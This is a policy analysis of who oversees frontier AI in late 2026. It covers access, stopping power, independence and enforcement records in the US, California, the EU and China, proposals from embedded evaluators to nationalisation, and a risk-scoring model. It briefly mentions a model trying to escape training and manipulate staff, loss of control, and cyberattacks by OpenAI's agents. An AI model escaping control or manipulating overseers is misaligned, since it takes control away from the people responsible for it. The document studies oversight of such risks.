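The order that Trump signed in early June suggests that companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before public release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Companies can decline without breaking the law. But later that month, the Commerce Department used export control law to force Fable 5, the country's leading model, off the market. The federal government therefore has some power to stop a model, though the Commerce Department's order restricted only who could use Fable 5 and did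 not stop Anthropic from training another model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the signatories' pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported at the time that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a signatory cancelled its audit next year, officials could complain, and consumer protection lawyers might argue that it had deceived the public, but nobody could fine it for breaking the accord itself.

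Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A president can tell such a body to monitor a voluntary accord and coordinate agencies. Only Congress can give it new legal powers to enter a lab or halt training, so for now it would have to rely on existing agencies' powers, such as Commerce's export controls. The Force's independence is also doubtful, because Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that want the best models for their own work and has publicly worried about the risk of not being first.

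### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it requires frontier developers to report catastrophic risks, take public safety measures and protect whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Unlike an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, it does not require third-party audits, so the state learns mostly what the companies choose to report. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the policy it actually uses, so the document the state receives may not be the one that guides the company's decisions.

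The penalties are small. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns in less than 11 minutes.

Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent verification organisations (private bodies that assess AI systems) and a public registry of AI auditors. State agencies are still implementing both laws, and neither yet puts an auditor inside every frontier lab.

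New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers had to register from November 2026, so in December 2026 the Act gives New York little more than a list of them. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported and Semafor called relatively strong in June. An adviser should check when each duty in such laws starts, because a governor can sign a law a year before anyone has to comply.

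California has some record of acting. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that, in the same week as the state's new proposals, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. The state took a risk by suing one of its most valuable companies, but the suit came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a court may reject it.

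### Bills and plans that bind nobody yet

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the discussion draft behind the bill applied its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

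The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but saw a weakness in its stopping power. It asked for tools that would let the government push companies to fix gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

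The draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. That could have left developers with less oversight than before if the federal rules turned out weak. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Trahan's November revision sets a federal floor instead and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. They think the prospects for federal legislation within a few months are grim but far from hopeless. Three other members of Congress have announced a separate SAFE AI Act.

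California's plan of 18 November goes further than any of this. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to issue an order, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

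The plan would also help with access and independence. Developers would have 48 hours to report most critical incidents, compared with 15 days now. CalMatters reports that the state might assign auditors to companies, which now pick their own. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that regulators would see auditors' findings unredacted, and that companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power they use to have AI do AI research. The state could cap that share.

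None of this can apply until the legislature acts, and it does not return until 7 December. Wiblin explains that a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the recommendations, but he left out the cap on AI research when he listed what he welcomed.

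The companies themselves are asking for rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the lab). The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and would slow frontier development as a whole. These requests make a law more likely, but they don't count under the four tests until it passes.

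### Evaluators inside the labs

Voluntary oversight has advanced most on access for outside evaluators. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Its first proposed step, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, was for every frontier company to host outside evaluators who could examine training as well as finished models, investigate incidents and publish their findings. OpenAI promised to do the same.

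Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

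Few evaluators get this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. When a lab says it has independent evaluators, an adviser should ask which tier they are in and whether they can publish unfavourable findings.

METR's first big study under the arrangement found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some readers found the study lacking in rigour, and attributes much of that to Anthropic's heavy redactions. METR saw a lot that the public did not. Zvi thinks labs are doing good by letting evaluators in, but have not given them the full access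 they promised.

The evaluators' independence is more doubtful. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Dan Hendrycks, who signed a statement attacking Anthropic in November, claims that many safety groups agreed with it privately but feared losing relationships or funding. His claim is second-hand and comes from a critic of the company, but it is consistent with what Saurous said in a less hostile setting.

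Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But those inspectors work for a public body that can restrict the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

There are also too few evaluators. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that verification organisations cannot find enough people with the skills needed for the strongest proposals. One such proposal, in Massachusetts, would give these organisations advance access to models and the power to question companies. Training auditors takes longer than passing a law that requires audits.

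#### A pledge that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's latest commitments show the difference between restraint and oversight. The company says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is finished and which research is exempt as safety research rather than capabilities research. The delay is probably real, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's staff might be able to check the 14-day rule from inside, but they could not enforce it.

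Even a pledge that the company keeps may achieve little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require delayed it by 126. The delays are short because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The figures depend on the accuracy of the forecasting model, but this explanation is plausible.

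### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest written powers over private labs. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against any company, including American ones, that offers such a model in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

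A company that breaks the rules or refuses the Commission access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue instead of 11 minutes.

A recall would remove a model from the European market but would not stop a training run in Texas. A lab could also keep a dangerous model for its own research, where the Commission's authority is less clear. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

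The Commission is more independent than Washington because it neither builds frontier models nor relies on them militarily, though it has to negotiate with the United States over trade. No fine or recall appears to have become public in the first four months of these powers, but that is too short a time to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to use them.

### China

China's binding rules deal mainly with services for the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Much of this review concerns political content. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they give officials no routine view of unreleased models.

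Officials can fill that gap through informal influence over the companies. They have also shown they will intervene even when the financial cost is high. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was to begin. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York.

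Those cases concerned finance and data. They are strong evidence that officials can stop companies, but weaker evidence that they would halt a risky training run that might put China ahead. The officials are independent of the companies but not of the national ambition to lead in AI, and if they did nothing, there would be no free press or opposition party to ask why.

### A state programme under present American law

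No government runs a frontier programme, so an adviser has to ask what oversight would apply if one began tomorrow. If the Pentagon ran it in secret, Congress could stop it by cutting off its money, though slowly. But for the most sensitive defence programmes, the law lets the Secretary of Defense brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Congressional oversight would then fall to eight people, most of whom would have no technical staff cleared to help them.

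Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have better access. They can read agency records, subpoena information and hear from whistleblowers (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Pentagon's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version. However, the Secretary of Defense can block an investigation on national security grounds, but must notify Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found this unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued.

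These overseers can check a secret programme, but it may take years, and the agency under investigation can fight back from inside the same government. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general wrote a critical report on the agency's secret detention and interrogation programme, but the public did not see even a heavily redacted version until 2008. When Senate staff investigated the same programme, CIA employees improperly accessed the computers the staff were using.

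Secrecy also weakens protections for staff who report problems. Federal law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

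The EU's AI Act would not fill the gap, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. If the project also sold its model to European businesses, the exclusion would not cover that civilian use.

### Seven safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should merge its AI development into one project. To make such a project safer, she recommends seven features, several of which depend on each other.

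In the pause process Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a junior engineer who suspects that a model is trying to escape its training environment contacts a designated colleague, who stops the run at once. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, and a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. A saboteur could abuse this process, so she also considers a slower one in which staff could only request a pause.

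A Board would have the final say on whether work resumes. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set limit. The team would need one before pretraining, after pretraining, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. A supermajority of the Board would have to agree each time. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The project would probably have to pause if it followed its own rules.

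The table compares her features with what exists in December 2026.

| Feature | What it involves | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a listed danger appears; they can also dissent safely | In part: some agencies have dissent channels, and an emergency system called CRITIC carries urgent intelligence to the president |
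| Pause protocols | Staff and leaders can both stop training, and restarting needs a safety case | No: labs have paused only by their own decision |
| Board oversight | Congress gives technical experts binding authority over training and internal use | No: the nearest model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can inspect weapons sites, but the Energy Department may reject its advice |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | In part: inspectors general exist but probably lack the expertise, and there is no risk team |
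| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for theft, threats of attack and internal power grabs | In part: intelligence agencies track rivals, and the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries keep an AI treaty | In part: Sandia National Laboratories studies remote sensing and verification, though not in a dedicated AI project |
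| Automated research plan | The Board limits what AI systems may do in AI research | No: California's proposed cap and Anthropic's 14-day rule are the nearest things |

The three features that are missing altogether are the ones that would let somebody say no to the project's leaders. The Board matters most, but Congress would have to create it, and even then it might not be independent. Hastings-Woodhouse models it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Trump dismissed one of that agency's commissioners in June 2025. A Board member who expected the same treatment might hesitate to vote against a run that the president wanted.

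Her design mainly addresses accidents and loss of control. Her report does not cover the risk that a government project would concentrate power, and she would keep the Board out of decisions about how the government uses its AI. A project with all seven features could therefore train its models carefully and still have nobody to stop a president from misusing them.

### Scoring companies and a state project

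The scores below describe early December 2026. The state column assumes a secret American defence project under present law, without the missing features. Adding up a column would mislead an adviser, because one "no" can make the other answers worthless. The American column overstates access at most labs, since only Anthropic has outside evaluators known to work at METR's level.

| Test | American lab under US oversight | The same lab under EU oversight | Chinese lab | Secret US state project |
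|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly: by the lab's invitation, with redactions | Partly: strong legal powers, so far untested | Partly: formal for public services, informal for the rest | Partly: a few members of Congress and an inspector general whom the Secretary can block |
| Stopping power | Partly: Washington can halt sales, but has no clear power over training | Partly: in the European market only | Yes | Partly: the president can stop it at once, Congress only slowly through funding |
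| Independence | Partly: labs choose their evaluators, and Washington is a customer | Mostly | Partly: independent of the company but not of the race | No: the president directs the project and can dismiss its watchdogs |
| Record of acting at a cost | Partly: the Fable 5 order and California's lawsuit | None yet | Partly: strong in finance and data, unproven on AI safety | None on AI: watchdogs have exposed other secret programmes, years late |

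## Choosing an arrangement under each kind of oversight

Proposals to change who controls frontier AI range from yearly audits to confiscation. To assess their safety, it helps to compare them on the same points: who owns the developer, who decides on releases, who gets access, who can veto, what law the change would need, and how it would affect the American lead.

### Companies under stricter rules

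OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law. Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, hire an outside auditor every year, protect their model weights and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the company could release the model without penalty.

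The plan would give the government access that companies now give only voluntarily. But a company could still ignore CAISI's advice, provided it published the findings and its response. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, so it could prevent California from adopting emergency shutdowns.

By 30 November the labs were asking for more oversight. Amodei had called for a power to block models, and OpenAI's founders, according to Ya Libnan, wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small developers cannot. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would meet much of this objection, but it would also exempt a small company that strips the safeguards from an open-weight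 model.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, criticises the rules from the other side. He reports that a draft bill supported by Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He unfairly treats this as permission for smaller disasters. Other laws would still cover smaller harms, and California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The greater difficulty is that a regulator would have to estimate the number of victims before any harm had occurred.

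#### Owners around the world

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep AI companies private but spread their ownership much more widely. Anyone could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry extra votes, and companies could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. The host government could still block a product or stop development until a company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

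Investors might not believe such a promise, so Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. He also describes data centres that would run only while enough foreign governments kept sending cryptographic approvals. These measures would make a seizure harder, but each copy of the weights would be another target for thieves, and someone who stole the approval keys could shut down the American data centres.

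Bostrom also thinks his model would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures are so high that the comparison barely supports either arrangement. Foreign ownership matters more for its effect on safety if it makes rival states less desperate to win. Bostrom thinks it might, though only slightly at present.

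He wrote in June 2025 that the existing system already resembled his model. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, which let foreigners own part of the company, brought the system closer to that model. The US government's June order on Fable 5, which for a time barred all foreigners from using the company's best model, moved it further away.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes public ownership in any form, including the government stakes that Trump officials reportedly discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if the government owned part of a lab, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that invention would suffer. He would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument is most persuasive to people who fear losing the lead to China, since those worried about accidents may not mind slower invention.

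### Control without ownership

Under soft nationalisation, a government can take control of labs in small steps rather than through a single law. It could tell them which customers to refuse, classify some of their research, decide who gets scarce chips, bar key staff from working for foreign rivals or put officials into the management. A government that mainly wants military uses and secrecy could get both this way without buying anything.

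American arms manufacturers already work under similar control. Bostrom points out that the US government usually owns no part of companies such as Lockheed Martin, but it vets their staff, restricts what they tell foreigners and places its own employees in their factories. It is also their main customer. This gives it more power over them than over AI labs, which sell mostly to businesses and the public. Anthropic, for example, could still raise money from investors after it lost its Pentagon work.

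Some people think this gradual process will stop well short of a formal takeover, because the companies are worth trillions of dollars and would fight a takeover in court. Those obstacles might not stop a government for long if it came to see superintelligence as a question of national survival. The gradual route also has a weakness that a formal takeover might avoid, which is that Congress may never vote on the whole arrangement, leaving no obvious occasion to create a board or an inspector for it.

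### Public shares and public laboratories

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would take half of the shares in the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values those shares at $7 trillion. A 5% yearly dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

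The commission could use its votes to block harmful shareholder resolutions, since half the votes are enough to defeat any resolution that needs a majority. But shareholders do not normally vote on training runs or product launches, so the commission would have to influence those through the directors it helped to elect.

Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the bill would give companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, with no shared directors, ownership or credit. Google, for example, could no longer use its advertising profits to pay for training. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would probably shorten the American lead, at least for a while. Sanders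 may accept that, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Kalash's doubt that the government would fairly regulate companies it partly owned. The government already buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. Non-voting shares would not solve the problem, because the government's income would still depend on the companies' profits.

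In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership, but only if the two companies fail financially. The research teams would become something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. The new agencies would pay civil service salaries and limit training according to its cost and public benefit.

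That should reduce the pressure to race, but researchers who could earn far more elsewhere might leave. The proposal also depends on a collapse that has not happened. Schneier and Sanders published it in August, three months before Anthropic's successful share sale.

Kim suggests a similar public role in computing and electricity, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, and extends it to AI models for uses such as codebreaking and national defence. The Authority's Tellico Dam project makes it an awkward precedent for safety.

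Ackerman wants the government to confiscate the companies without waiting for a collapse, and to pay their owners nothing. He rejects the example of France, which paid large sums for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s.

### A single national project

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and their main researchers to move to a secure site. Private companies might still own much of the project on paper, but the national security agencies would be in charge.

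In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to fund the project, authorise multiyear contracts and give AI supplies the government's highest purchasing priority. The recommendation did not include an independent overseer.

The original Manhattan Project had almost no oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A secret AI project today would have somewhat more oversight, but still nobody would have a clear right to refuse the president.

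### Projects shared with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the AI companies would pay for shared data centres and conduct the largest training runs there. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they disagreed. The threat of withdrawal would have some force because the chip industry depends on Taiwan and on a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines.

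Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties. These are his own judgments, with 1 the best.

| Property | Private project | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe against accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its leaders to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
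| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks add up to 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others. This sum overstates the allied project's advantage, because the other six properties don't matter if the project never starts. Private and national projects tie, but Belfield expects a national project to be better at preventing theft and accidents, and worse at avoiding war and misuse by its leaders. This is close to the trade-off an adviser has to weigh.

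He also expected frontier data centres to become so expensive that governments would want to share the cost. That reason has weakened because American companies have so far raised the money themselves.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, an international organisation that succeeded in building the first global network of communications satellites. Members invested money, received a return and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over some European members.

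Copying those rules would give America's partners a real veto over decisions such as whether to release a model. The rules would not prevent competitors, since the Soviet Union set up a small rival satellite network despite them. Forethought does not claim that an international AGI project is the right approach, and it acknowledges that AGI has more important military uses than communications satellites did.

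### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Owner | Who decides on release | Who gets access | Who can veto | Legal route | Likely effect on the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Private investors | The company | Customers | Nobody outside the company | New federal law | Short delays |
| Bostrom's global investment | Investors worldwide | The company | Customers, within government limits | Host government | Company law, pledges and treaties | Small |
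| Soft nationalisation | Private investors | Company and government | Customers the government permits | Government | Mostly existing powers | Small at first, larger if research becomes secret |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half public, half private | The company's managers and board | Customers | Public commission, indirectly | New tax law | Probably shorter |
| Schneier and Sanders' public laboratories | Government | Public agency | General public | Congress | New law after a market collapse | Probably shorter |
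| Single national project | Government, or companies on paper | President and project leaders | Mainly officials and staff with clearance | President | Funding, contracts and priority orders | Shorter at first, perhaps longer later |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Governments and companies | US government | Partners, on agreed terms | US government; partners can withdraw | International agreement | Slow start, then perhaps longer |
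| Intelsat model | Member states | Members, by weighted vote | Members | The US, or enough other members | Treaty and national laws | Slow start |

### How far the Defense Production Act reaches

A president who wanted to move quickly would probably look first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War-era law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains why the Act's reach depends on what the government demands.

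| Demand on a lab | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve government orders before other customers | Well established |
| Report on training, tests and security | President Biden used the DPA for this in an order that is no longer in force |
| Supply an existing model without the company's limits on its use | Disputed |
| Retrain a model to remove its safeguards | Harder for the government to defend |
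| Hand over the company itself | The DPA's power to take property lapsed in 1953 |

The government can argue that removing Anthropic's limits on an existing model would change only the terms of sale. The law lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic can reply that it sells no unrestricted version of Claude, so the government is demanding a new product. Under the law's regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

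Forcing a lab to retrain a model looks much more like demanding a new product. It might also violate free speech rights, if courts decided that training a model is a form of expression. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the law to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe.

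Courts have had no chance to settle this. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped Hegseth's threat within days and chosen the supply chain designation instead. Refusing a formal order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may change a company's behaviour without any court ruling.

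Using the DPA in this way could still do considerable political damage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning that it would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law. The law needs that support because it expires unless Congress renews it. The last extension that Rozenshtein mentions ran through September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the Trump administration turned to the DPA again in October to increase fuel production, so at least some of its powers appear to have survived. An adviser should check which parts are in force and until when.

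Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for repeatedly stretching "national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. That history would make it easier for a president to claim that the law covers AI. It would not give him ownership of a lab, which Ackerman hopes to achieve through the DPA.

In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills without clear authority from Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A lawful takeover would probably need a new law, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If half the shares covered by Senator Sanders's bill are worth $7 trillion, buying all of them would cost about $14 trillion. His bill avoids the payment by using a tax, but the companies would surely argue in court that taking half their shares is still a seizure.

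A president has easier ways to gain control over labs than government ownership. He can write conditions into contracts, offer chips and electricity to labs that cooperate, or use export controls, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Most of these can begin without a vote in Congress.

### Weighing the three dangers

State leadership is safer if it prevents more harm from accidents and lone actors than it adds through abuse of control:

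accidents prevented + lone-actor misuse prevented > abuse added

The next table applies this rule to four situations. A risk point is a fixed amount of expected harm (the chance of an event times the damage it would do), so points for different dangers can be added. All the scores are assumptions. "Oversight" here means effective oversight, in which the overseers have access, independence, the power to halt work and the will to act.

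| Who is under oversight | Company: accidents + lone actors + abuse | State: accidents + lone actors + abuse | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 | Company, by 2 |
| Companies only | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 | Company, by 7 |
| State project only | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | State, by 5 |
| Both | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | Equal |

Without oversight, the company gets a slightly higher score for accidents because it has domestic rivals as well as foreign ones, and a higher score for lone actors because it has many more users. The state gets three times the company's score for abuse because it commands the army and police and would have no outside company to refuse its orders. With oversight, the company's score for accidents falls by half and the state's score for abuse falls by two-thirds. The second reduction is the bolder assumption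 because it requires someone to be able to stop the president.

The ranking follows from these assumptions, so the table cannot show which choice is actually safer, but it can help identify which disagreement matters. With no oversight of either, the company's total is 11. The state scores 7 for accidents and lone actors together, so it is safer only if its abuse score is below 4. Someone who trusts the government that much should prefer a state project even without oversight, but someone who scores its abuse at 5 should prefer the company.

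The company would also lose its advantage if competition made it careless enough to raise its accident score from 6 to more than 8. The unsupervised state would then be safer, despite its high score for abuse.

If only companies are under oversight, the company is rated safer however much one trusts the government's intentions. Even with an abuse score of zero, the state would have 7 points against the company's 6, because nobody independent would be checking the state's safety work. If only the state project is under oversight, its abuse score would have to rise from 2 to more than 7 before the company became safer.

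When both are under oversight, a single point decides which is safer. The state's only advantage is its lower score for lone actors, and that advantage could mostly disappear once an equally capable open-weight model came out. If both then scored 2 for lone actors, the company would be safer by one point. But if an overseer could hold the state's score for abuse to 1 instead of 2, the state would be safer.

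Some people would also weigh the dangers differently. A government that used AI to escape elections might stay in power for decades, while a country could recover from many accidents within a few years. Someone who counted abuse double for this reason would prefer the company when both are under oversight, with a score of 7 against the state's 8. They would still strongly prefer the state if it alone had oversight, with a score of 8 against the company's 13.

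#### When oversight may not work

Real oversight is seldom completely absent or completely reliable. Let p be the chance that oversight of the companies works, and q the chance that oversight of the state project works. The company's expected score is then 11 − 5p and the state's is 13 − 7q. The state is safer when

q > (2 + 5p) / 7

If companies have no effective oversight, a state project is safer as long as its own oversight has more than a 29% chance of working. If oversight of the companies has a 50% chance of working, the state's oversight needs more than a 64% chance. If oversight of the companies is certain to work, a state project can at best match the companies' safety, and only if its own oversight is also certain to work.

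This is a good way to test a politician's promise to create a strong board after a takeover. An adviser who thinks there is a 40% chance that the board will exist and work should compare 40% with the threshold, instead of using the bottom row of the table as if the board were already in place.

OpenAI's blueprint would raise p, but perhaps not by much, because CAISI could not stop a release. A law that let a regulator block dangerous models would raise p more. The seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would mainly lower the state's accident score but leave its abuse score high.

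### Undoing a bad choice

The table assumes that a government chooses once and cannot change its choice later. If the government could reverse a takeover, it might reasonably try one that looks worse on average.

Suppose neither arrangement has oversight, and the state's abuse score is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The average is still 6, so the state's expected total remains 13. Its total is 9 in the good case, which is better than the company's 11, and 17 in the bad case. If the government could always return the labs to private hands in the bad case, the expected total would be 10, the average of 9 and 11, ignoring the harm done before the return. A reversible takeover would then be safer than leaving the companies in charge, but an irreversible one would be more dangerous.

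If the return works with probability r when it is needed, the expected total is 13 − 3r. The takeover is worth trying only if r is above two-thirds. The government most likely to abuse the project is the least likely to give it back, so r may be low in the case where it matters.

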